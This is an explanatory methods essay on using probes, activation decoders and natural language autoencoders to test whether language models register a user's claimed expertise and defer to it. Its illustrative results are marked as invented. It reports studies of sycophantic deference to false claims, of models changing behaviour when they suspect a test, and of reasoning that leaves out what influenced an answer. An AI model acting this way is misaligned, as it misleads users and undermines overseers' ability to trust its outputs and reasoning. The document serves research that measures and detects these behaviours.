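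Li and colleagues then trained a model on facts about fictional people with made-up attributes, but did not train the decoder on them. The decoder scored zero on all six attributes, from country to favorite board game. In a later test, they trained only the decoder on the facts. It answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, even though the activations came from a model that had never learned the answers. Guessing explains some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but a decoder that reported only what the activations contained should not have given any of these answers.

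The 73% agreement on PRISM may not mean that the decoder reads the model's assumptions from its activations, even though the decoder matches those assumptions more closely than it matches the truth. The decoder began as a copy of Llama and probably shares its stereotypes, so if it recovered the topic of a conversation from the activations, it could make the same mistakes independently.

A fictional credential would test this more directly. Researchers could teach a model, but not the decoder, that "Corvane fellows" are senior heart specialists, and then have a user claim to be one. If the decoder's output described the user as an expert, that information would have to come from the activations. A failure would be ambiguous, because the decoder might be unable to output facts it was not trained on, as in Li and colleagues' first test.

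Transluce's next design, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), makes it easier to see what information the decoder received. It compresses the activations through a bottleneck before a second model, the decoder, uses them to predict behavior. If the bottleneck passed on a concept for medical vocabulary but none for the user's knowledge, an answer of "expert" would probably be the decoder's own inference.

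### Describing an activation without asking about it

The question given to a decoder can suggest an answer. For example, a decoder asked whether the user is an expert may output "yes" because the conversation sounds medical. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this by training a model to describe an activation without any question about its content.

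Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction ĥ close to h. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

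where h̄ is the average activation. It is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions mentioned traits of users that the context implied, such as gender and occupation.

One case involved a mistaken belief about a user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they could check without relying on the descriptions. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

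Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer this method to asking the model a follow-up question. The question can prompt new inferences, and the model may not answer honestly. They suspect that the verbalizer is less able to add inferences because it receives a single activation, not the whole conversation, but they warn that it could still describe something the activation doesn't contain.

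In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested traits that a model reports poorly. They used blog posts by people of different ages and English essays by people with nine native languages, after removing texts that revealed the answer. Qwen3-8B identified these traits more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

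This suggests that Qwen's activations contain more information about an author than its answers would show. However, the verbalizer was first trained on summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and may have learned from them which clues to mention. The advantage may also be limited to weaker models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

### Catching a fluent but wrong description

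Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can identify an activation while explaining it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the user is a doctor" whenever a prompt contained the name of a drug. The reconstructor could learn to turn this phrase into an activation for drug names. The reconstruction would then be good even when the statement was false, such as when a patient with no medical training asked about a prescription.

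*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately instead of scoring the description as a whole. It also compares reconstructions with activations from unrelated texts, which shows how much similarity to expect by chance.

The decoder's claims about the text are the easiest to check. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study, claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, although this test was unreliable for individual texts. If "medical professional" appears at one token and "worried patient" at the next five, the first claim deserves little weight.

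But a description can recur and still be wrong. In the drug-name example, "the user is a doctor" would recur throughout the prompt. A better test would be to give a judge the descriptions from matched prompts, without the prompts themselves, and check whether the judge can tell the cardiologist from the cardiologist's patient.

A researcher can also edit a description and observe how the model's answers change. In one case, the Anthropic researchers changed statements that even numbers earned a reward to say that they earned a penalty. They reconstructed an activation from each version and steered the model along the difference between the two. The model then gave more odd numbers, which the user had requested, and the effect was stronger than with a random vector. For expertise, a researcher could change "the user is a physician" to "the user is a patient". The answers should then become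 less technical, though this test would have the usual limits of steering.

Training can reduce false claims to some extent. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accurate claims near the end of training, which made the descriptions more accurate, but applying it throughout training made them vague. The judge could check only claims about the text and how it might continue. It ignored claims about the model's internal state, so the reward did not directly affect claims such as "the model believes the user is an expert". In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead trained the verbalizer to capture the range of activations that fit a description. This limited the growth of false claims while keeping the descriptions useful.

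The most relevant test for a credential cue is whether descriptions help predict the effect of changing a prompt, since adding "I am a cardiologist" is such a change. Karvonen and colleagues ran this test on several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders. Bazzani and Mossing report that none of them did better than predictions from the transcript alone. Descriptions may therefore suggest what a model has encoded without helping to predict whether its answer will change.

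### When the reasoning doesn't mention the user

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, so an experimenter might check the reasoning for mentions of a user's credentials. If it doesn't mention them, that is only weak evidence that the user made no difference to the answer. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks with 280 different user identities. The tasks included predicting their own behavior in a dilemma, estimating whether they could solve a hard problem, and grading an answer. The user's identity should not have affected the results of any of these.

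On average, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident in its predictions about itself when the user was a well-known person in AI. For Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, the drop was 5.0 points. Only 118 of the 14,066 runs the researchers checked (0.84%) had reasoning that mentioned who the user was. The researchers could see only summaries of these models' reasoning, so the true rate may be higher. But most of the drop in confidence remained when they turned reasoning off.

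Zhong and colleagues also compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Identifying the user as Askell lowered the confidence of 22 models, significantly in 16. Older models often mentioned the user: GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63%.

Stated expertise worked differently. The researchers invented 32 users who worked at AI companies and varied one sentence about their jobs. Describing the user as someone who tests AI models for misaligned behavior lowered Claude's confidence by 3.8 points with reasoning turned on, but only 1.7 points with it off. For some of these users, Claude mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning in up to 25% of responses.

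This expertise is unusual because it concerns testing the model itself. Claude may have become cautious because it suspected a test rather than because it thought the user knew more. For some identities, it mentioned this suspicion in its reasoning in up to 48% of responses. The result still matters for where to place a probe, because a probe at the end of the user's message reads the activations before the reasoning begins. If the model works out what a credential implies only while reasoning, that probe could show no change even though the credential affects the answer.

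### What outsiders can test

Companies rarely give outsiders access to the activations of their most capable models, but outsiders can still change only the user's identity and compare the answers. Zhong and colleagues did this with matched identities. They isolated the effect of the employer by giving the same invented person an ordinary job in one version and a job at an AI organisation in the other. They then compared the invented person at the AI organisation with a famous person at the same organisation to isolate the effect of being recognised.

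To test the effect of a stated credential, someone without access to the model's activations could compare "I am a cardiologist" with "I am a carpenter" and "My brother is a cardiologist". Follow-up questions about reading material or unfamiliar terms would show whether the model treats only the first user as a specialist. If it does, the credential has changed what the model's answers assume about the user, and the word "cardiologist" alone can't explain the change. If the answers don't differ, only the activations could show whether the model registered the credential.

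Detecting small differences in confidence between identities takes many questions. In Zhong and colleagues' study, one identity's average confidence over 100 questions varied randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so a difference of less than about 1.2 points between two identities would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Outsiders can run probes and decoders on an open model instead, but the results may not apply to the closed model they care about. When Zhong and colleagues repeated their study on the open model GLM-5.2, famous people in AI again lowered the model's confidence. But Askell, whose identity had the largest overall effect on Claude, ranked only 45th on GLM-5.2.

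## A worked check of a claimed credential in a deference experiment

In an experiment much like the cardiologist example, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions. The user suggested an answer and claimed to be an expert in the area, an expert in a different area, or not an expert. Accuracy differed by at most 0.02 between the three claims, whether the suggested answer was right or wrong. But when the user presented a wrong answer as a shared view ("We think the answer is X"), average accuracy fell by 0.29, to 0.28. Seo and colleagues didn't check whether the models had registered the claims of expertise, and they acknowledge that outputs can't show what a model represents internally.

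Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found the opposite in medicine. Five open models first answered a medical question correctly, and then a user challenged the answer with a false claim. The models gave in to self-described physicians 9.0% of the time and to laypeople 5.1% of the time. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in, compared with those for laypeople, were 2.62 times as high for physicians, 2.19 times as high for medical students and 1.23 times as high for nurses.

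A manipulation check would have been useful here too, even though the claimed role had an effect. Students influenced the models much more than nurses did, which is odd because students are still in training. The models may estimate that students know more, or the word "medical" may influence them more than any estimate of expertise does.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked inside the models. A user gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and claimed beginner, intermediate or advanced knowledge of a subject. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with self-described beginners 48.7% of the time and with self-described advanced users 45.8% of the time. Agreement changed about as little in most of the other six models, but Pythia's rose by 7.2 percentage points from beginner to advanced.

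To explain this, Wang and colleagues compared the average activations for each level of claimed expertise in a late layer of two models. In Llama, the averages for beginners and advanced users had a cosine similarity of 0.903. Both pointed almost directly away from the average for prompts with no claim of expertise, with similarities of −0.955 and −0.990. Wang and colleagues concluded that models don't encode the user's expertise.

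This evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The strongly negative similarities suggest that Wang and colleagues centred the activations by subtracting the overall average. The centred averages of four equally large groups must add up to zero. If one group is very different because its prompts lack a whole sentence, the averages of the other three will tend to point together in the opposite direction.

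For example, suppose the averages are (−15, 0) with no claim, (5, −1) for beginners, (5, 0) for intermediate users and (5, 1) for advanced users. The cosine similarity between beginners and advanced users is 0.92, but the second number separates them perfectly if individual prompts stay close to their averages. A probe trained to distinguish the levels could use that number, but Wang and colleagues didn't train one.

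Their own results give another reason for doubt. When they attributed the opinion to someone else ("A professor of computer science… and they believe"), Llama's agreement rose from 23.9% for beginners to 35.3% for advanced speakers. The averages for these levels were also very similar, so comparing them missed a difference that changed the model's answers.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, suggest that models may discount what users say about themselves because anyone can claim authority. In their own experiment, a wrong answer from a board-certified physician reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34% in three models, while the same answer from a first-year medical student had almost no effect. The models evidently distinguish medical ranks, but the experiment doesn't show that they apply those ranks to users, because the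 wrong answers came from third parties.

### Prompts whose words don't reveal the label

The check below is an illustration, and all of its results are invented. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether an assistant defers more to pharmacists about medicines. Each prompt mentions two people's jobs and then asks the assistant to confirm a mistaken opinion, such as that ibuprofen is safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin. (Together they raise the risk of bleeding.) The opening sentence has four versions. Ignoring capital letters, they differ in only four pairs of neighbouring words:

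| Opening sentence | User's job | "pharmacist and" | "driver and" | "and my" | "and I'm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm a pharmacist and my sister is a bus driver. | Pharmacist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| My sister is a bus driver and I'm a pharmacist. | Pharmacist | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I'm a bus driver and my sister is a pharmacist. | Bus driver | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| My sister is a pharmacist and I'm a bus driver. | Bus driver | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

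All four sentences contain the same words, so a classifier that counts single words gives them the same score. Each word pair in the table appears once with a pharmacist and once with a bus driver. A linear classifier's scores for the two pharmacist sentences therefore add up to the same total as its scores for the two bus-driver sentences, whatever weights it gives the pairs. A logistic classifier can do no better than give every sentence a probability of 0.5.

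The design needs both clause orders, because if every sentence began with "I'm", the word pair "pharmacist and" would identify every user who claims to be a pharmacist. The two jobs must also take the same article. If they were optician and bus driver, for example, "I'm an" would identify the user as the optician.

Accuracy can be misleading on these prompts. If a classifier gives "pharmacist and" and "and my" a weight of 1 each, the two pharmacist sentences score 2 and 0, and the two bus-driver sentences both score 1. A cut-off of 1.5 classifies three of the four correctly, although the classifier has learned nothing about who has which job. The AUC is 0.5, because one pharmacist sentence ranks above both bus-driver sentences and the other ranks below both.

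Because of the balance, a classifier also can't identify the user's claimed job from runs of up to four characters, which Garg included in the word-only classifier for the education conversations. The shortest run that connects the user to the job is "m a p", which has five characters including the spaces.

Longer fragments still reveal the user's job. "I'm a pharmacist" appears only when the user is the pharmacist, so a linear classifier that counts three-word fragments classifies every sentence correctly. A non-linear classifier can do the same with word pairs, by learning that "pharmacist and" means the user is a pharmacist when it occurs with "and my" but a bus driver when it occurs with "and I'm".

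### From the user's job to the user's expertise

A probe that separates these sentences shows that the model attributes the job to the speaker rather than the sister, but not that it has inferred any expertise. A model could track who the pharmacist is, as it would in a story, without estimating what that person knows about warfarin.

The experimenter can test this by adding questions about buses, such as what a soft brake pedal means, and training the probe to predict whether the user's job covers the question. "I'm a pharmacist" now appears equally often in both classes, so even a linear classifier that counts three-word fragments falls to chance. A linear probe should succeed only if the model has combined the user's job with the subject of the question.

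Here are some invented expertise scores:

| | Question about medicines | Question about buses |
|---|---|---|
| User is the pharmacist | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| User is the bus driver | 3.3 | 4.8 |

Being the pharmacist raises the score by 1.8 on medicines and lowers it by 0.4 on buses. The average of these two changes, 0.7, is a general advantage for pharmacists, perhaps because the probe also responds to education or status. Half the difference between them, 1.1, is the effect of having a job that covers the question.

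A job that fits the question could raise the score just by making the question less surprising, as with Fuentes and Mueller's relevant and irrelevant occupations. Keeping both people in the same field, as in "I'm a pharmacist and my sister is a pharmacy student" and the same sentence with the roles swapped, would reduce this problem. Such prompts would also help explain why Ping and colleagues' models gave in to medical students so often.

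### Testing the probe

A probe trained on only one pair of jobs could learn something specific to pharmacists and bus drivers. Suppose the experimenter instead writes prompts for 40 pairs, each combining a health profession with an unrelated job, such as dentist and roofer. The experimenter trains the probe on 24 pairs, uses eight others to choose the layer, and tests the probe on the remaining eight. No profession appears in more than one group.

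Held-out professions also make the task much harder for word-only classifiers. A non-linear classifier that has memorised the training jobs has no information about what a dentist does. A classifier that uses pretrained word vectors does have some, since "dentist" is close to "tooth" in most of them. The word-only floor should therefore include such a classifier. The invented AUCs on the test pairs are:

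| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear, counts of one to three words | 0.50 |
| Non-linear, counts of one to three words | 0.51 |
| Non-linear, pretrained word vectors | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the model's activations | 0.86 |

The probe's AUC is 0.24 higher than the best word-only classifier's, and it is above 0.5 on all eight test pairs. A probe performing at chance would exceed 0.5 on all eight pairs about once in 256 attempts. The number of job pairs matters more than the number of prompts, because hundreds of prompts about the same dentist and roofer provide little evidence about other professions.

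Before looking at the test results, the experimenter should also choose which token and layer to probe, because trying all of them on the test prompts would probably produce a good score somewhere by luck. The last token of the user's message, where Chen and colleagues applied their control probes, is a sensible choice.

Steering results can depend on this kind of search too. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, built a direction from prompts in which a "verified source" endorsed an answer. They added it to prompts with no endorsement, at various layers and strengths. In Gemma-4, the strongest setting changed 10.6% of previously correct answers, but a clean rerun changed only 1.7%.

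### Mentions that aren't claims

The probe should give a low score when a prompt mentions a credential that the user doesn't claim. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, used a similar control for suggested answers. They compared the effect of real suggestions with that of sentences such as "One of the listed options is B", which name an answer without endorsing it.

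The experimenter could test the trained probe on negated and quoted claims before a question about medicines. The invented figures below are changes in the expertise score compared with a prompt that has no opening sentence:

| Opening sentence | Change in score |
|---|---|
| I'm a pharmacist. | +1.6 |
| The hero of my novel says, "I'm a pharmacist." | +0.4 |
| I'm not a pharmacist. | +0.1 |
| The form has a box for pharmacists. | +0.3 |

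The quoted sentence contains the phrase "I'm a pharmacist", so a probe that relied on those words would score it almost as high as the real claim. The small increases could come from the word "pharmacist" or from the medical subject. An increase of 1.5 for the quotation would be a serious problem, even if the probe did well on the balanced prompts.

### Does the direction affect the answers?

The claim "I'm a pharmacist" moves the score by 1.6, so a steering test can reasonably use a push of 1.6 along the probe's direction. The experimenter adds this push to prompts with no credential, then adds 100 random vectors of the same length to the same prompts, one at a time. The experimenter could measure the reading level of answers to neutral questions, such as how warfarin works. Suppose the probe's direction raises the reading level by 0.4 grades and none of the random vectors raises it by more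 than 0.2. The probe's direction would then have an effect that random pushes of the same size rarely have.

Steering is harder to interpret when the prompt suggests an answer. For each question, Joswin and colleagues subtracted the activation without a hint from the activation with a physician's hint. Adding this difference back on the same question switched between 63% and 82% of answers to the hinted one. Adding the average difference over all questions switched at most 7%, no better than a random vector.

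The researchers conclude that the effect of authority is tied to each question. A simpler explanation is that the activation difference for a single question mostly represents the suggested answer, such as "B". The hints suggest different letters on different questions, so averaging across questions would largely cancel this out. A neutral question with no suggested answer avoids the problem.

### A behavioural check

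The same neutral questions provide a behavioural check without steering. If the pharmacist gets more technical answers than the bus driver after the balanced opening sentences, the user's job has affected the answers. Individual words can't explain the difference, because both versions contain the same words. The experimenter should ask these questions, and any direct question about how much the user knows, in conversations separate from the deference test.

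How often the model recommends seeing a professional may be an even more sensitive measure than reading level. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on mental health cases written from the perspective of a patient, a caregiver or a clinician. Models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers but only 66% of answers to clinicians, and the pattern held in every model. This suggests that many models respond to a professional role when they have a practical reason to. It may not reflect an estimate of expertise, since telling clinicians to consult a clinician would be strange whatever their skill.

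### Measuring deference

The usual measure of deference is how often the model adopts the user's wrong answer. It can miss a real effect because a model may become less sure of the right answer without abandoning it. For multiple-choice questions, Yao and colleagues instead measure how much of the right answer's lead the suggestion removes:

gap = ln p(right answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

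Suppose the model initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 and the wrong one 0.10, for a log-probability gap of 2.08. When the bus driver suggests the wrong answer, the probabilities become 0.70 and 0.20. The gap falls to 1.25, so the push is 0.83. When the pharmacist suggests it, the probabilities become 0.55 and 0.35. The gap falls to 0.45, so the push is 1.63. The model keeps the right answer both times, so counting changed answers would show no difference, although the pharmacist's push is almost twice as large.

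The choice of questions matters for the same reason. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, first asked models each question many times to see how consistent their answers were. On economics questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave in to a later suggestion 7% of the time if it had always given the same answer, and 77% if its answers had varied. A test with only questions the model answers consistently could show no deference to anyone. The experimenter should include some questions on which its answers have varied, and choose them before adding any credentials.

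### What each outcome permits

The table assumes that the prompts are balanced and that the probe has passed the tests above on other professions.

| Does the probe separate the prompts? | Does deference change? | What the experimenter can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model registered the credential, and the user's job affected deference. Steering on the deference questions can test whether the registered expertise caused the change. |
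| Yes | No | There is evidence against greater deference to this credential on these questions, within the precision of the experiment. The model may have registered the claim but doubted it. |
| No | Yes | The model used the user's job in some form that the probe missed. |
| No | No | The experiment doesn't show whether the model defers to people it takes for experts. |

The experimenter in the cardiologist example hoped to find a successful probe and unchanged deference. Even with that outcome, the null result needs a margin of error. Suppose the assistant confirms the mistake in 24% of 800 prompts from health professionals and 23% of 800 prompts from other users. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.2 to 5.2 percentage points. This includes the four-point difference that Ping and colleagues found between physicians and laypeople, so the experiment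 couldn't rule out an effect of that size. Comparing the two versions of each question directly would usually give a narrower interval.

A change in deference is informative even when the probe fails, because with balanced prompts deference can differ only if the model is sensitive to who has which job.

### When the probe fails

A probe can fail even when the model has registered the credential. As with the Python probe, the experimenter may have chosen the wrong layer, or the direction may not carry over to the new prompts. The model may also represent expertise in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

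Joswin and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to establish that information is absent. They trained probes to read the correct answer from activations on questions without hints, then tested them on questions where the physician's hint had changed the model's answer. Accuracy in Gemma-2-9B fell to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the researchers concluded that the model had erased the correct answer.

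But they tested the probes on questions chosen because the model gave the hinted answer. In late layers, which largely determine the output, a probe for the model's answer would naturally read the hinted one. The model could still represent the correct answer in a different form. To check this, they would have to train new probes on prompts with hints and test them on new questions.

The behavioural check can help identify a bad credential probe. If pharmacists get more technical answers on the balanced prompts but the probe scores them the same as bus drivers, the probe has missed a difference that affects the answers. If neither measure changes, the experimenter could try a stronger credential, such as a paragraph about twenty years in a hospital pharmacy. If the probe misses even this, it is probably a poor instrument. If it detects the paragraph but not "I'm a pharmacist", that is some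 evidence that the short claim had little effect on the model's estimate.

The experimenter can also try other layers or a non-linear probe, but each attempt raises the chance that one will succeed by luck, so they would need to confirm any success on new professions.

### Registered but disbelieved

As in the cardiologist example, the user's mistake is evidence against the claimed credential. The model may therefore correct the user as it would anyone else, even if it defers to users it classifies as pharmacists.

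The order of the prompt makes it possible to look for this doubt. The activation at the end of the opening sentence can't reflect the mistake, because the mistake comes later. The experimenter can compare the score there with the score at the end of the message, using a probe trained and tested at each position. A third measurement, at the end of messages that contain a correct opinion, shows how much the score changes simply because the message continues. The invented figures are the differences in score between pharmacists and bus drivers:

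| Where the probe reads | Pharmacist minus bus driver |
|---|---|
| End of the opening sentence | 1.7 |
| End of the message, correct opinion | 1.5 |
| End of the message, mistaken opinion | 0.4 |

The mistake removes most of the difference, while a correct opinion removes very little. The model probably registered the claim and then lowered its estimate of the user's expertise. Even if the difference had stayed at 1.5 after the mistake, the model might still have discounted the claim, because a probe trained only on believable claims may not detect discounting.

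The experimenter could also vary how credible the credential is. A system prompt could state, "Verified profile: the user is a pharmacist and the user's sister is a bus driver", or the same sentence with the two jobs swapped. If deference rises with the verified profile but not with the user's own claim, the model probably discounts what users say about themselves. Kumar and Chopra tested eight models and found that, in most of them, wrong answers from a "verified source" had more influence than the same answers from a self-described domain expert. However, this source wasn't a person, so the result doesn't show how a verified user would affect the models.

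The main experiment would be better with mistakes a pharmacist might plausibly make, such as relying on guidance that has recently changed. Obvious errors are still useful for measuring how much evidence it takes for a model to stop treating someone as an expert.

### Why dropping failed trials creates bias

Analysing only the prompts that pass the check can create an effect where none exists. The probe scores each prompt separately, so an experimenter might, for example, keep only the pharmacist prompts with high expertise scores and the bus-driver prompts with low ones.

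Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each asked by both users. Half are technical, and the assistant confirms the mistake in 50% of them. The rest are everyday questions, and it confirms the mistake in 10%. The user's job makes no difference, so deference is 30% for both users. But technical language raises the expertise score whoever is asking, so pharmacist prompts pass more often when the question is technical and bus-driver prompts pass more often when it isn't:

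| User | Technical questions kept | Everyday questions kept | Deference, all prompts | Deference, kept prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 30% | 36.7% |
| Bus driver | 300 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 30% | 26.0% |

The deference rate on the kept prompts is (400 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.1) / 600 = 36.7% for the pharmacist and (300 × 0.5 + 450 × 0.1) / 750 = 26.0% for the bus driver. The assistant appears to defer to pharmacists 10.7 percentage points more often, but only because a larger share of the pharmacist's remaining questions are technical.

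Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment comparable at the start. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres warn in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment and What to Do about It* (2018) that dropping people because of something measured after the treatment can make the groups differ, even if the researcher applies the same rule to both. The main analysis should therefore include every prompt, whatever its probe score.

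Experiments on language models can partly avoid the problem, because the experimenter can ask the model the same question once with each credential. If the experimenter drops a question from both groups whenever either version fails the check, the two groups will contain the same questions. In the example, deference would then be the same for both users, as it should be. The result would apply only to the remaining questions, so it should accompany the full analysis, not replace it.

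Ping and colleagues kept only conversations in which the model's initial answer was correct, which is safe because the user hadn't yet claimed a role. They also excluded refusals and off-topic replies, which is riskier because these came after the claim. If the models refused physicians and laypeople at different rates, the remaining answers for the two roles could come from different mixes of questions. Reporting the number of exclusions for each role would show whether this is a serious concern.

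### From an open model to a closed one

A successful check on an open model doesn't show that a closed model also registered the claim. For example, if a probe shows that Gemma registered "I'm a pharmacist" but GPT-5.4's deference doesn't change, the experimenter still doesn't know whether GPT-5.4 registered it.

Open models already differ too much for this to be a safe assumption. In Ping and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B gave in to physicians who challenged its answers 20.8% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B did so 0.5% of the time. Kumar and Chopra's authority direction influenced answers in four families of open models. In Gemma-4, the direction tracked whether the prompt contained an endorsement but didn't reliably affect the answer. Kumar and Chopra also tested three closed models, but only on their behavior.

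The experimenter can still run the behavioural check on GPT-5.4, using the balanced opening sentences and neutral questions inside and outside the claimed field. The experimenter can use open models to judge how far to trust the result. If the technical level of an open model's answers usually changes when the probe detects a credential, and rarely changes otherwise, a similar change in GPT-5.4 would be reasonable evidence that it registered the credential too.
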